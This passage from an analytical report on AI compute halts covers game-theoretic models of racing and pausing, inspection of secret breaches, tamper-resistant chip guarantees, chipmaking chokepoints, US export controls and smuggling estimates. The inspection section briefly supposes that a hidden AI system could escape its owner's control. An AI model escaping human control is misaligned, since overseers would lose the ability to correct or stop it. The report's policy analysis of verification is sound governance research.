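On the same argument, a state should race even with perfect verification, because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. It should therefore minimise its largest possible regret, the difference between what it gets and what the best choice would have given it. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100 and the status quo is worth 0. If a state pauses and its rival wins, when the state could have won by racing, its regret is 200. If winning is always good, a state that races has less to regret.

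Including catastrophe reverses the result. If racing leads to a catastrophe worth −1,000 that a pause would have prevented, the regret from racing is 1,000, and pausing is the better choice under the same rule. Defenders of the argument can correctly answer that a pause prevents nothing if the rival cheats and causes the catastrophe anyway, but their case then depends on verification again.

The last premise is that uncertainty favours speed, but a state needs to be almost certain of its rival's good faith only if stopping alone is far worse than a mutual race, as in the trust dilemma with S = −100. Those who hold the premise reason that a state cannot know whether its rival has started to cheat, and that every secret advance leaves the rival with less work to do, so suspicion should grow until both sides race. They conclude by backward induction that both sides should race today.

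Delay may also make the outcome of a race safer, which gives states a reason to wait. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 per cent if both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, and to 7 per cent if they do so for 24 months. These figures assume that the danger from both projects ends when the first country reaches the most advanced level in the model. If the other country carries on to that level, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent.

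The argument is more persuasive about who would cheat. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely has the most to gain from a breakout and may also take the fewest precautions. Fear of AI would do little to deter such a government, so a halt would still need inspection and a credible penalty.

### The pressure to keep up

Governments also have to deal with companies at home that are racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each gains by finishing sooner but bears only part of the added danger. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1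 per cent. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that companies might welcome a binding limit on all of them even if none would slow down alone.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Gan also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the developers in that model decide only once, so the model cannot show whether the threat of later retaliation would restrain them.

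Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

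Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more cautious, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

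The setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, so the game lacked the shared catastrophe that could make rival powers prefer restraint. The players' behavior is still a reason not to assume that decision-makers will switch from racing to pausing once the danger passes a calculated threshold. If governments respond as these players did, evidence that a rival is holding back may do more to keep them in a halt than another warning about AI's risks.

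## Could a secret breach of an AI halt be found in time?

A government may want to keep a halt but doubt that it would detect a rival's secret project in time to respond. Recent models suggest how late detection could come without ending the halt, and which factors would change that limit.

### How much hidden progress an agreement can survive

When Fudenberg and Koh allow for hidden progress in their model, they assume that each firm deploys its AI models after a lag of L and that its rival learns of them only then. As explained earlier, a firm that races in secret while its rival paces at speed g can build a lasting lead of L(1 − g).

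Whether the lead makes cheating worthwhile depends on the hazard, the rate of disasters above the safety threshold. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), firms will not pace permanently, however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, they can pace permanently however long the lag is, because even a head start does not make racing worth the danger. Between the cutoffs, they can pace permanently only if the lag is no longer than L*, the point at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

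For a constant hazard h, the value of cheating in their model simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so that pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.75, cheating is worth 0.38 with a lag of 0.1 and 0.42 with a lag of 0.5. The two are equal at a lag of 0.27.

| Hazard | Longest lag (L*) | Lead a cheat builds in that time |
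|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | – |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | No limit | – |

These figures are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and do not appear in their paper. They are in the model's own units of time, not months or years. At the annual rates used earlier to illustrate the model (α of 40 per cent, β of 20 per cent, r of 25 per cent and g of one half), the longest lag is about eight months if the hazard is 11 per cent a year and about four years if it is 15 per cent. Two governments that disagreed slightly about the danger could therefore disagree greatly about how good inspection had to be.

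The model also assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and poses no danger until its owner deploys it. A state could use a hidden system immediately for research or espionage, which would make cheating more attractive. But the system could escape its owner's control before anyone else knew it existed, and that risk would discourage cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an "embedded evaluator" from an outside body such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. This would shorten or remove the lag. The equivalent for a compute halt would be foreign or international inspectors inside each country's leading laboratories, which is much more to ask of a government than of a company.

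### Learning that a rival has stopped

A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can also prevent a halt from starting. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop, a decision they cannot reverse. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using what they have already built does not. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would want to stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

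Now suppose the news takes a random time to arrive. If it takes too long on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(h − α + β)/(rα),

where the symbols mean what they did above. With their values of h = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 periods. If these are annual rates, a firm would be willing to stop first even if its rival took 15 years on average to notice, because a race with a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year is worth so little. At a hazard of 0.55, the limit falls to 6 years.

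When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. If news travels fast enough, their expected overshoot past the sensible stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Faster news does not always help when each firm fears that its rival may never stop. It makes stopping first safer, since a reasonable rival would soon follow, but it also means a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news takes three years on average to arrive, reasonable firms could both stop at an agreed moment. If it takes one year, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a reasonable firm would be willing to stop first.

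Monitoring in this model shows that a rival has stopped. Inspectors of an existing halt would look for signs that a rival had restarted, so the result is more relevant to how a halt begins. It suggests having inspectors in place before the halt starts, so that neither side gains much by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

### Why a pause gets harder to guard

Once a pause has begun, growing compute can shorten the time available to respond to a breach. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The payoffs are again C = 2.5, T = 3.2, N = 1.0 and S = 0.6 (Gan writes R for N).

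Suppose the follower cheats. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the follower gets 1.0. Otherwise the follower gets 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) on average, which is no better than complying if

q ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32.

The ratio from the grim-trigger condition, (T − C)/(T − N), here sets a minimum chance of detection instead of a minimum discount factor. A 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it.

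In the model, inspectors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw = 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, so inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a breach are good enough.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the rate of findings per month. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to a country than a race, so it will not pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the threat works only if the window is at least 6.89 months, a length Gan calls the critical window.

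In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and takes less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' permitted AI models has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average discovery that deters it, in months | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
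|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The follower's catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement can't be sustained after that, although the pause in Plan A is meant to last five years.

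A standard of inspection that works at first can fail later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be in time if the follower began cheating at the start of the pause. If it began in month 12, it would catch up in 8.61 months, before the inspectors discovered the breach.

Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a government that cheats still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require a finding every five months on average. Each country would then lose 5.2, over three times what it gains from cooperation. The two countries would accept such losses only up to a 49 per cent chance of discovery. An agreement on these terms would deter a government that weighed the odds as Gan assumes, but would give little protection against one that valued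 victory more.

### What would buy more time

The table gives the last month in which the two countries would support the pause, for different monitoring costs and different delays between discovering a breach and restarting development.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gan's baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
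| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost extends the pause to month 31.8, after which the follower could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart in month 36.

The growth rate of compute has a similarly large effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, support ends at month 10.9. In this model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a halt that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

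The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Reducing the 10 per cent risk assumed in the payoffs by a similar proportion raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months and support lasts until month 25.5. The research requirement would be worth having as long as it raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 per cent.

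Countries that are more alike have less time to find a breach. The follower in the main example gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and this share falls as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would not depend on this learning. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would not pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost. At half the cost they could begin a pause, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

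If the countries also start with equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the length of the pause depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures the lead in months of full-speed progress at the start of the race. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries cannot sustain a pause. If the lead must be nine months, the pause can last until month 5.7, and if it must be twelve, until month 12.4.

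### How far to trust the dates

Gan's working paper is unrefereed, and Gan says its values for survival and for control over AI are not based on evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 is also a choice, and halving or doubling it makes the difference between a pause of almost three years and no pause. The calibration of the race is illustrative.

In Gan's model, the leader's position counts as lost once the follower overtakes it. But in the simulation, when a follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, yet the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Gan's dates apply if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

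Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, support can end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

The model leaves out two drawbacks of monitoring. Its inspectors never report a false violation, so they can't set off a race by mistake, as noisy alarms could in earlier models. Its monitoring cost also covers only resources, not the security risk of being inspected. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. For example, inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to attack the centre.

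The direction of Gan's result is more robust than its timing. In every variant where the countries have any time to respond, they have less after 24 months than at the start.

### What inspectors could look for

Finding a breach is only part of the task. Gan refers to an American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating was strategically important, and having countermeasures ready in time. Inspectors of a compute halt could collect information from chip declarations, data centre visits, electricity records, satellite images and insiders.

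A secret project has to choose between speed and concealment. At full rated speed, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The table below scales up from that baseline, and its power figures use the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations at full rated speed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 0.7 megawatts |
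| 10,000 | 4 months | 7 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 70 megawatts |

Real training runs are slower than this, and cooling and other equipment add to the power they use. A thousand chips could fit in an ordinary building without attracting much notice, but the run would take years, which would give inspectors time to find them. A hundred thousand chips could finish the run in weeks, so inspectors would have to find the site while the state was building it. Satellites could help, because a site of this size needs large cooling systems and power lines.

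Satellites and electricity records would be little help if a state broke the halt in a data centre it had already declared. A forbidden training run and ordinary service to customers can both keep the chips busy, and the building looks the same from above in either case. Treating every rise in power use as a breach would produce many false alarms. Inspectors would need access to the computers, or to records that the operator could not falsify.

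Chip declarations let inspectors compare what factories have made with what they find in data centres. A mismatch is hard to interpret because chips break and shipments go astray. A state that has diverted chips to a secret site can therefore claim to have lost them.

Detection times varied widely under older agreements. Members of the vitamin cartels compared sales every three months, whereas CoCom learned of the Toshiba sales from an insider about three years after the first delivery. Only the shorter lag would fit within the response window in Gan's main example. Insiders can reveal work that satellites can't detect, but nobody can control when they come forward.

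### Chips that report on themselves

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if outsiders could verify what the chips had been used for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to fit each AI chip with a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could certify what the chip had computed, or block computations that an agreement banned.

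Rival states would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states could design it together, or that each of two rival blocs could supply its own security processor. Every output would then pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if they disagreed, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to deceive the other side.

A state could still corrupt the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch production and examine one finished device in every thousand in great detail. If a batch contains n corrupted devices, the chance that at least one enters the sample is

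1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that inspectors select at least one corrupted device is 10 per cent if 100 devices are corrupted, 63 per cent if 1,000 are, and over 99 per cent if 5,000 are. About 380 corrupted devices would give the 32 per cent chance in Gan's example. The inspectors would still have to recognise the fault in a device they selected.

Sampling works best against violations that need many chips, such as training a forbidden model. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single corrupted device might be enough to steal a powerful model from a protected system. The chance of sampling that device is 0.1 per cent.

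The proposal also addresses missing chips. If each chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, the authorities could refuse to renew the licences of any that a state claimed to have lost. A state that had really lost them would give up nothing. But older chips lack the device, so states would have to track them by other means. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for secret sites and report what they find, as they do with nuclear programmes.

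### Easy to leave or hard to break

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they do than if they blocked forbidden work. Chips that only report leave a state free to break the agreement at any moment, but they also let loyal states respond immediately once a breach is discovered. Chips that block forbidden work would slow down a state trying to break the agreement, but one that had secretly found a way round them could race while its rivals were still trying to unlock their own.

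They support this with a simple model. The status quo is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a chance d of ending in catastrophe, and the state that cheats first has a chance p of winning if there is none, compliance is better when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, a state cheats only if it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Suppose rapid reporting keeps that chance down to 60 per cent, but a flaw that unlocked only the cheat's chips would raise it to 90 per cent. Cheating is then worth 0.81 without the flaw and 1.22 with it, compared with 1 for complying, so the state cheats only if the flaw exists.

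The result is sensitive to W, the value of victory. If W is 2, a 56 per cent chance of winning, only slightly better than even, is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Treating the two outcomes as equally bad makes a race look less attractive than it would be, and the agreement more stable.

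How quickly a cheating state could pull ahead depends heavily on how it gets round the restrictions on its chips. If it had to open and alter each chip by hand, its project would grow slowly and the other states might have months to notice. If it found a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once, the others could fall far behind before they responded. The cheat might also be able to veto any change to the rules on the others' chips, which would leave it as the only state free to race.

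If an agreement is easy to leave, its collapse could lead to a sudden and reckless race, because both sides could move all their chips to forbidden work the same day one of them left. Such an agreement would also be unsafe if a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage. Chips that blocked such work would be better in that case, though Aarne and Petrie do not consider such a rapid victory plausible at present.

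An agreement that survived a breach would be harder to trust, because finding one secret data centre would make members wonder whether there were others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time.

### Setting limits by breakout time

Members could also set the halt's limits to give inspectors more time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A similar rule for AI would set the permitted level of capability, and the number of chips each party could hold, low enough that a secret project would need at least a certain time to reach a dangerous level.

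Such a limit could be well below the level at which AI itself becomes dangerous. Stronger models help researchers build their successors, so progress may be fastest just before that level. A model that is harmless in itself could still leave a cheat only a few months' work from a dangerous one.

One version of the proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, which could still leave a year to respond if the estimate were badly wrong. The parties could permit either stronger models with fewer chips or weaker models with more chips. If the strongest existing models were already too close to the danger level, the parties might have to delete them. Deletion would help only partly, because a cheat could start from any model already released for public download.

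The estimate would be much harder to make for AI than for Iran. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, then calculate how long it would take to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they would have to predict how quickly researchers could make discoveries, and a government that wanted looser limits could always argue that discoveries would come more slowly.

The limits would also have to change. Suppose a secret project would take three years with the chips it could hide. If a leaked method made training three times as efficient, a year's progress on the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the project might take only one year. To restore the original margin, the members would have to cut the number of chips a cheat could hide by two-thirds, or lower the permitted level of capability.

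Such a limit would address the problem in Gan's model, where a fixed ceiling on capability lets the response window shrink from 12 months to 5.74 in two years. But it would require states to give up chips or models they had been allowed to keep, and under a consensus rule any one of them could refuse. The members could agree in advance on a formula to tighten the limits automatically, although they would then have to trust its estimate of how fast a rival could cheat.

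## Whose participation would a halt on AI compute need?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first govern a halt alone. They host most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the companies that train leading models, but neither makes all the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. How many other states would have to join depends on whether the halt stops the supply of new chips or the use of existing ones.

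### The makers of new chips

A leading AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. The factories that make these parts use lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

| Stage | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
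| The best older lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, and SMIC without EUV machines | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, and CXMT and XMC on a small scale | South Korea, United States, China |
| Training of leading models | About a dozen developers | United States, China |

The last row is a rough count of the five AI developers that signed the White House accord plus the six Chinese firms that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as China's leaders. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train leading models.

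A halt on new chips would not need every company in the table. If all the HBM makers stopped, the processor factories could not finish a leading AI chip. The nearest substitute is slower memory, which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, seems to have used in about half of this year's output.

Having several stages also makes secret supply less likely. Suppose three companies make processors, three make HBM, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of secretly supplying a cheat. The chance that at least one company at either stage does so is 14 per cent for each stage. The cheat needs a supplier at both stages, and the chance of that is only 2 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because Samsung works at both stages and one government could order several companies to supply the cheat.

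### The owners of existing chips

Chip owners can keep using their chips without the supplier's permission. If 100 owners each had an independent 5 per cent chance of misusing their chips in a given year, at least one almost certainly would.

Ownership is more concentrated than that example suggests. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By location, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Other countries still have a lot of compute. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which these countries would have had roughly 4 million.

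A site can matter without being among the largest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but at full rated speed Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

Inspectors would also have to know who was using each chip. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

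A halt on new chips would therefore be easier to maintain, but it would leave all this existing compute in place. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 60 per cent of the total computing power, and delaying the halt by a year would leave about 2.5 times as much compute to guard.

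### Who would be tempted to leave?

Chip-exporting countries would bear much of the cost of a halt. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At $40,000 each, Epoch's rough price for one current model, that would be $236 billion in revenue, part of which would go to suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those suppliers could use some of their factories for other products, but even if the net loss were only a tenth of the revenue, it would be almost five times the $4.9 billion in transfers that Chowdhry and colleagues calculated for the sanctions on Russia. Taiwan might also object because its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it.

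Caps on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their proposals, could cost exporters less than a complete halt. If a cap halved output and the price doubled, chipmakers' revenue would stay the same, although each would have more to gain by secretly exceeding its quota.

A halt's appeal to a country close behind the leader depends on which gap the halt freezes. Scher and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies could catch up with American models in about six months if only America paused, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. A halt on new chips would lock in an American advantage of about seven to one in installed compute. China would therefore have reason to prefer a limit on training, which would freeze a much smaller gap, while the United States might prefer a halt on new chips.

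A third kind of member could profit by renting out computing time for training that the halt forbids. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in these nearby countries.

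### Paying a laggard with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) proposes that a leader share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees to hold back. In the model, two states build up basic AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any new discovery by the leader could produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. Doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

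Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, both act as they would have without a pact.

In one of their examples, δ is 0.95 and research succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A discovery that both states hold is worth 0.45 per period to each, or about 8.6 in all. Without a pact, even a laggard with no hope of winning would do research, because its expected gain of 3.4 per period exceeds the cost, including accidents, of 1.25.

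A leader so far ahead that the laggard cannot catch it breaks the pact. It gains 8.6 by keeping one discovery to itself and would then lose about 6.4 from the laggard's later research, partly through accidents and partly because the laggard would find out more for itself. A leader that might be overtaken has much more to lose, since the difference between winning and losing is worth 5 in every later period.

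In this example, the pact works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. The laggard would rather try to overtake if the gap is one, and the leader would rather stop sharing if it is three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". Higher stakes can help sustain the pact. If the loser's penalty is only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap. But when basic discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race.

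Cash payments can fail in cases where sharing works, and vice versa. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing earlier, so the deal may collapse from the start. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race.

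The pact can also survive some secrecy. Even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, the laggard may have no reason to cheat when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would be severe. If the leader's discoveries are secret, it can share one at regular intervals. But a run of bad luck could leave it with nothing new to share, and the laggard would take this as a breach.

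Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. They note that about 40 countries could build such weapons and nine have them. They also discuss the historian Swango, who rejects the view that the treaty was such a bargain. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

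This pact would not halt AI development, because the leader would continue towards transformative AI. In a mutual halt, the leader would need something else to share. Sharing discoveries about how to train AI would shorten the laggard's breakout time, so sharing medical or industrial uses of existing models would be safer. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the leader's technology remotely without learning how it works. The leader could cut off that access after a breach.

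### America's embargo on AI chips

The American controls on AI chips for China show how a compute embargo works in practice, although China never agreed to them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the restrictions to more chips |
| April 2025 | It restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules |
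| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China later restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved buyers |
| January 2026 | US officials begin reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, and the United States restricts remote access to advanced chips |

The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A 25 per cent tariff gave the US government a share of the revenue. By 11 May officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 has about the same rated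 speed as an H100, so the approved chips could have provided about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 output. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

Most of the approved chips seem not to have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing held them back. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. It also reportedly fears that American ones contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. That fear could also make it hard to agree on monitoring devices inside chips.

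The main relaxation of the embargo on China came from the United States, the country that leads it. CoCom's members had also used exceptions, but they had to ask one another first. The United States could reverse its policy on H200s on its own, and foreign suppliers that had given up sales to China had no vote.

American, Dutch and Japanese export rules are most alike on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for the best older machines, and Japan began requiring them for 23 types of equipment. American rules also restrict how American engineers can help advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch rules still let ASML sell less advanced machines to China, which provided more than a third of its sales in 2024. Even so, Epoch AI expects the lack of EUV machines to keep SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from matching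 the newest foreign chips before 2030.

### From selling chips to renting them

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding US export controls by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a compute halt would need a much lower threshold.

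The rule also covers some chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Suppliers have to ask who owns the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. A halt on using existing chips would need similar checks everywhere, which depend on local companies and governments telling the truth.

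BIS also claims that its October 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. National Law Review predicts that this claim will surprise many companies. This is an example of the problem Farrell described, in which one side retaliates against conduct the other thought was allowed.

The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and meets reporting requirements. It has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Pressure on havens may therefore work when they depend on American chips and trade.

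### How many chips were smuggled?

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The table gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, with its 90 per cent range. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and ChinaTalk is a publication about China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
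| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole period to the end of 2025 is 660,000, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it collected allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false reports and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. This assumption alone makes the range very wide, since 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of anywhere from 125,000 to a million.

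Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sold. CNAS (2025) had used similar evidence, including 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The first method gave a central estimate of 530,000, and the second gave 700,000.

The agreement between the three organisations is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Much of their remaining disagreement is about which chip models the smugglers moved, since each newer chip counts as several H100s.

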